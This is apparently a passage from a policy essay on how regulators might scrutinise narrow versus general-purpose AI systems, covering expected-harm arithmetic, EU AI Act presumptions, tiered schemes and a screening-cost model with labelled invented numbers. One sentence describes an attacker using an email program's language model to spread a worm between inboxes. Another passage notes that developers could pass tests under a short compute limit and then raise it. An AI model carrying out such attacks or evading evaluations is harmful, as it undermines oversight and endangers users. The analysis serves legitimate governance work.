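*R* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

A narrow system can do fewer things, but the expected harm from any one of them can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general assistant can do 1,000 things and each has a 0.1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, for a total expected harm of $100,000. A narrow tool that does one thing, with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, has an expected harm of $1 million, ten times as much.

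A narrow system can still pose serious risks. One example from biology is ESM3, a protein model that Qureshi and colleagues want the EU to regulate more strictly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a social media algorithm that only recommends posts but can threaten a democracy if it amplifies hate speech and people act on it. They also point out that restricting a module's access does not make its output safe. If an email program sends out whatever its language model writes, an attacker can use the model to spread a worm from one inbox to the next.

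A narrow system can also cause a lot of ordinary harm by doing its one job badly for many people. Wang and colleagues note that programs used in hiring, credit scoring and choosing tenants raise much the same concerns about fairness and accountability. They recommend regulating uses and effects rather than a model's technical features. On this view, a program that rejects job applicants needs careful testing because of what it decides, and the model's other abilities matter little. Rules for an entire general-purpose model tend to be broad, with few requirements suited to any particular use.

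Regulating by use works well when someone can name the use in advance. It is less helpful for unintended abilities, such as those that transfer from other skills, or for the broader bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

One can still defend a weaker version of the argument, in which narrow systems need fewer tests but not less thorough ones. If a tool can do three things, a tester has three things to examine instead of three hundred, but being narrow doesn't make it safe to examine those three less carefully. A specialised hacking model should get the same hacking tests as a general model with the same skill, though it may not need the tests on medical advice.

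### What over-inclusion costs

Scrutiny is costly, but it is less clear who would pay and how much. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that people who want to regulate uses instead of models fear that burdensome licensing and numerous technical standards would stop model developers from experimenting.

A loose definition of general-purpose AI could cover many small developers. The most direct evidence from them is a survey cited by Uuk and colleagues, in which nearly half of the EU start-ups thought their systems were general-purpose under the 2022 draft of the AI Act. The survey does not show what complying would have cost them.

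One benchmark of advanced mathematics cost about $14,000 per model to run. Five benchmarks at that price would cost roughly $70,000, not including the cost of specialists to look for dangerous abilities. A large developer could easily afford this, but a company with three employees might abandon the product. These are the costs of testing general models, though, and most narrow tools would need much cheaper tests.

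Being classed as general may also be less of a burden than developers fear, because in the EU it brings mostly paperwork unless the model also has systemic risk. But some of that work is the same however many customers a product has. If understanding the rules and writing the documents takes 200 hours, that is about a tenth of one employee's working year, even for a product with only a hundred customers.

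A company that sells in several countries may have to do some of this work more than once. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI in 17 of the 20 jurisdictions it examined, with little agreement among them. The same product could therefore be classified as general in one country and narrow in another. The practical burden is smaller than one might expect from the number of definitions, because the most elaborate ones tend to have the fewest legal consequences.

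Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, rather than particular models or uses. This would exempt small companies without anyone having to decide which systems count as narrow. California's revenue threshold works similarly. But the proposal would also exempt a small company with a dangerous product. The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents belonged to a small firm and ran on an old Mac.

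### Grading systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Several schemes are meant to avoid drawing a single line between narrow and general systems. The Future of Life Institute sets a system's tier by counting how many of three strengths it has. *Autonomy* means carrying out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. *Generality* means doing a wide range of tasks, including ones the developer did not train it for, and being able to learn more. *Intelligence* means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

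| Tier | Condition | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Authorities approve the company's evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
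| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it is very good at one task but neither general nor autonomous. It also puts GPT-3 in Tier 1, because that model was general but not very competent. It puts OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2 because it is both general and competent.

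Tier 1's requirements are heavier than one would expect from a scheme meant to spare narrow systems. A chess program plays better than any human, so it counts as strong in intelligence. Taken literally, the rules require national authorities to audit and red-team it wherever people can use it. A transcription program as accurate as a professional typist would need the same audits. If a company sold it in 30 countries and the authorities didn't accept each other's results, it would need 30 audits.

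The tiers also don't distinguish between harmless and dangerous skills. A model that designs toxins as well as an expert chemist would be in Tier 1 with the chess program, unless it could also act on its own. A hacking agent that works without supervision would reach Tier 2, but so would a self-driving car that matched an expert driver. The scheme seems to need an extra rule that puts systems in dangerous fields in a higher tier, however narrow they are.

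### Measuring degrees instead of setting tiers

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, suggest measuring generality, capability and control separately, each as a matter of degree. They measure the first two from a curve of success against difficulty, much like Hernández-Orallo's measure of consistency. *Control* is how deliberate and reliable a system's actions are, which they measure by how predictable the states it passes through are:

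*Control* = *H*max − *H*

*H* is the entropy of the states the system visits, which measures how unpredictable they are, and *H*max is the highest possible entropy. They average this over situations where the system usually succeeds.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo give the example of a simple game in which a program moves around a grid towards a goal, and some squares are pits it can't escape from. If the grid has 16 squares and the program spends equal time on each, its entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so its control is 4 − 4 = 0. If it spends equal time on the same four squares, its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so its control is 4 − 2 = 2. They measure risk as the chance of falling into a pit, and argue that more control reduces it because the program strays less from a successful path.

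Generality probably affects risk in two ways. A system that can do more takes longer to check, but if it can do all the easy tasks, people know what to expect from it. A narrow system may fail at an easy task for no obvious reason. In a grid world, for example, a program trained mostly with goals in the upper half might never reach a goal in the lower half, even one a few steps away. So narrow systems are not necessarily more predictable, though the argument for lighter scrutiny tends to assume they are.

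Control makes a system safer only if the system's goals are safe, as Burden and Hernández-Orallo recognise, because a system that reliably pursues a harmful goal is worse than one that pursues it clumsily. The scheme is also only a way of measuring systems, with no pass marks, no inspector and no point at which a developer would have to do more.

### Presuming that a model is general

A third option is for a regulator to presume that every new model is general until its developer shows otherwise. EU law already includes similar presumptions, though none goes that far. One is that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the criteria for rebutting this presumption as qualitative and discretionary, so a small developer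 might struggle to know in advance what evidence would be enough.

The European Commission's draft guidelines presume that a broadly marketed AI system is intended for high-risk uses, particularly, according to DLA Piper, where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The law firm Freshfields says a provider could not exclude these uses with a sentence in its terms of service, and would have to describe the intended use across its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

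Some systems with a listed high-risk use can also qualify for an exemption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider must document its own assessment before release, and that systems that profile people cannot qualify. The provider again has to show that the exemption applies, but largely through documentation.

Documentation would be weak evidence that a model is narrow, because it mostly describes what the developer meant to build. Tests would be better. If a regulator picked tasks at random from a long list outside the model's purpose, the model would have to fail 299 in a row for the regulator to be 95% confident that it can do fewer than 1% of the tasks on the list (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The developer wants the model to fail these tests, so someone else should choose the tasks and write the prompts.

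The regulator could ask for much less from simple systems. The maker of a chess program that accepts only board positions could describe the input and output in a paragraph, and a tester could confirm the description in minutes. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot's model would have to do the full set of tests. The burden would stay on developers, but the amount of work would depend on the system.

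Few governments could run such a scheme under their current definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition identify general-purpose models by a written description, the kind of content they produce, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a trigger based on capabilities and a power to designate particular models.

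The table compares the three schemes. The presumption of generality is not an existing law, so its entries describe how it would most naturally work.

| Scheme | Who has to prove what? | What would trigger a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Authorities audit systems in Tier 1; companies must provide evidence or proof from Tier 2 upwards | It names no trigger, but a system that moved up a tier would have new duties |
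| Burden and Hernández-Orallo's degrees | Nobody, because it is only a way of measuring | None |
| Presumption of generality | The developer must show that the model is narrow | Any change that makes the developer's evidence out of date |

### Testing again after a change

None of these schemes works for long without a rule about retesting, because a system that was narrow at release may not stay that way. Training compute alone would be a poor trigger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) identifies four techniques that can make a model more capable without necessarily crossing a compute threshold:

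- substantial fine-tuning,
- reusing an existing model to train a new one, as in distillation,
- expanding an existing model, and
- letting the model do much more computing when it answers.

The last of these is easy to miss because it requires no training. A model could pass the tests with a short limit on how long it can work on a problem, and the developer could raise that limit a month after release.

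Changes to the software around the model matter too. A transcriber might start to accept spoken instructions, which are a new kind of input, or gain the ability to email its transcripts. It makes sense to repeat the out-of-purpose tests after either kind of change, after any fine-tuning, and before the developer publishes the weights. A new colour scheme or a faster server shouldn't require retesting. Developers update their products often, so the repeated tests have to be cheap to run.

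### A screening example with invented numbers

Doctors often screen for disease by giving everyone a cheap test, then giving a full test to those it flags. A regulator could screen AI models the same way. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose developers present 1,000 models as narrow in one year, and some are *mislabelled*, meaning they have a dangerous ability outside their stated purpose. The regulator screens every model for such abilities at $2,000 each and gives the flagged ones a full test at $200,000 each. The screen wrongly flags 10% of the correctly labelled models. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full test finds every dangerous ability and the developer then prevents any harm.

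In the base case, 5% of the models are mislabelled and the screen misses 20% of those:

- Of the 50 mislabelled models, the screen flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the other 950, it wrongly flags 95.
- The regulator therefore runs 135 full tests, which cost $27 million. With $2 million for the screening, the total is $29 million.

Fully testing all 1,000 models would cost $200 million. Screening saves $171 million but lets 10 mislabelled models through, so the saving is $17.1 million for each missed model. If a missed model does more harm than that on average, the regulator should test everything fully. In general, the break-even harm is:

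*H* = (*cost of testing everything* − *cost of screening and follow-up tests*) / *number of missed models*

The table shows what happens when the share of mislabelled models and the miss rate change.

| Mislabelled | Missed by the screen | Full tests | Mislabelled models released | Cost of testing | Break-even harm per missed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 107 | 2 | $23.4 million | $88.3 million |
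| 5% | 4% | 143 | 2 | $30.6 million | $84.7 million |
| 5% | 20% | 135 | 10 | $29.0 million | $17.1 million |
| 5% | 50% | 120 | 25 | $26.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 20% | 20% | 240 | 40 | $50.0 million | $3.8 million |
| 20% | 50% | 180 | 100 | $38.0 million | $1.6 million |

Suppose that one missed model in 100 causes $1 billion of damage and the others cause none. The average harm is then $10 million, so screening is better in the first three rows and full testing in the last three. If one missed model in 10 is that harmful, the average is $100 million and full testing is better in every row. In the base case, screening costs $29 million and catches 40 models, so even screening isn't worth its cost if the average harm is below $725,000.

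When the screen's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, the cost of testing falls by $3 million because the regulator has fewer flagged models to follow up. An agency that judged the scheme by its budget would therefore prefer the screen that misses more.

The share of mislabelled models and the miss rate would probably not stay fixed, either. If a narrow label brings lighter treatment, more developers will want one, and some will learn what the screen checks for. A scheme that started with the values in the third row could move towards those in the last, where the break-even harm is less than a tenth as high.

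To detect this, the regulator could fully test a random sample of the models that passed. In the base case, 865 models pass, 10 of them mislabelled. Testing 100 of the 865 would cost $20 million and have about a 71% chance of finding at least one mislabelled model. Adding a second kind of screen would be cheaper. If each screen missed 20% and their misses were unrelated, only 4% would get past both, although false alarms would increase. In practice the misses would probably overlap, because an ability that appears only with an unusual prompt could escape both screens.

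A screen for out-of-purpose abilities won't flag a correctly labelled tool whose stated purpose is dangerous, such as one that finds software flaws or predicts how a virus could become more infectious. If 50 of the 1,000 models were tools like this, fully testing those 50 would cost $10 million, or less if the tests covered only the danger in question. The regulator could find most of them from their labels, since it is hard to sell a tool for finding software flaws without telling customers what it does.
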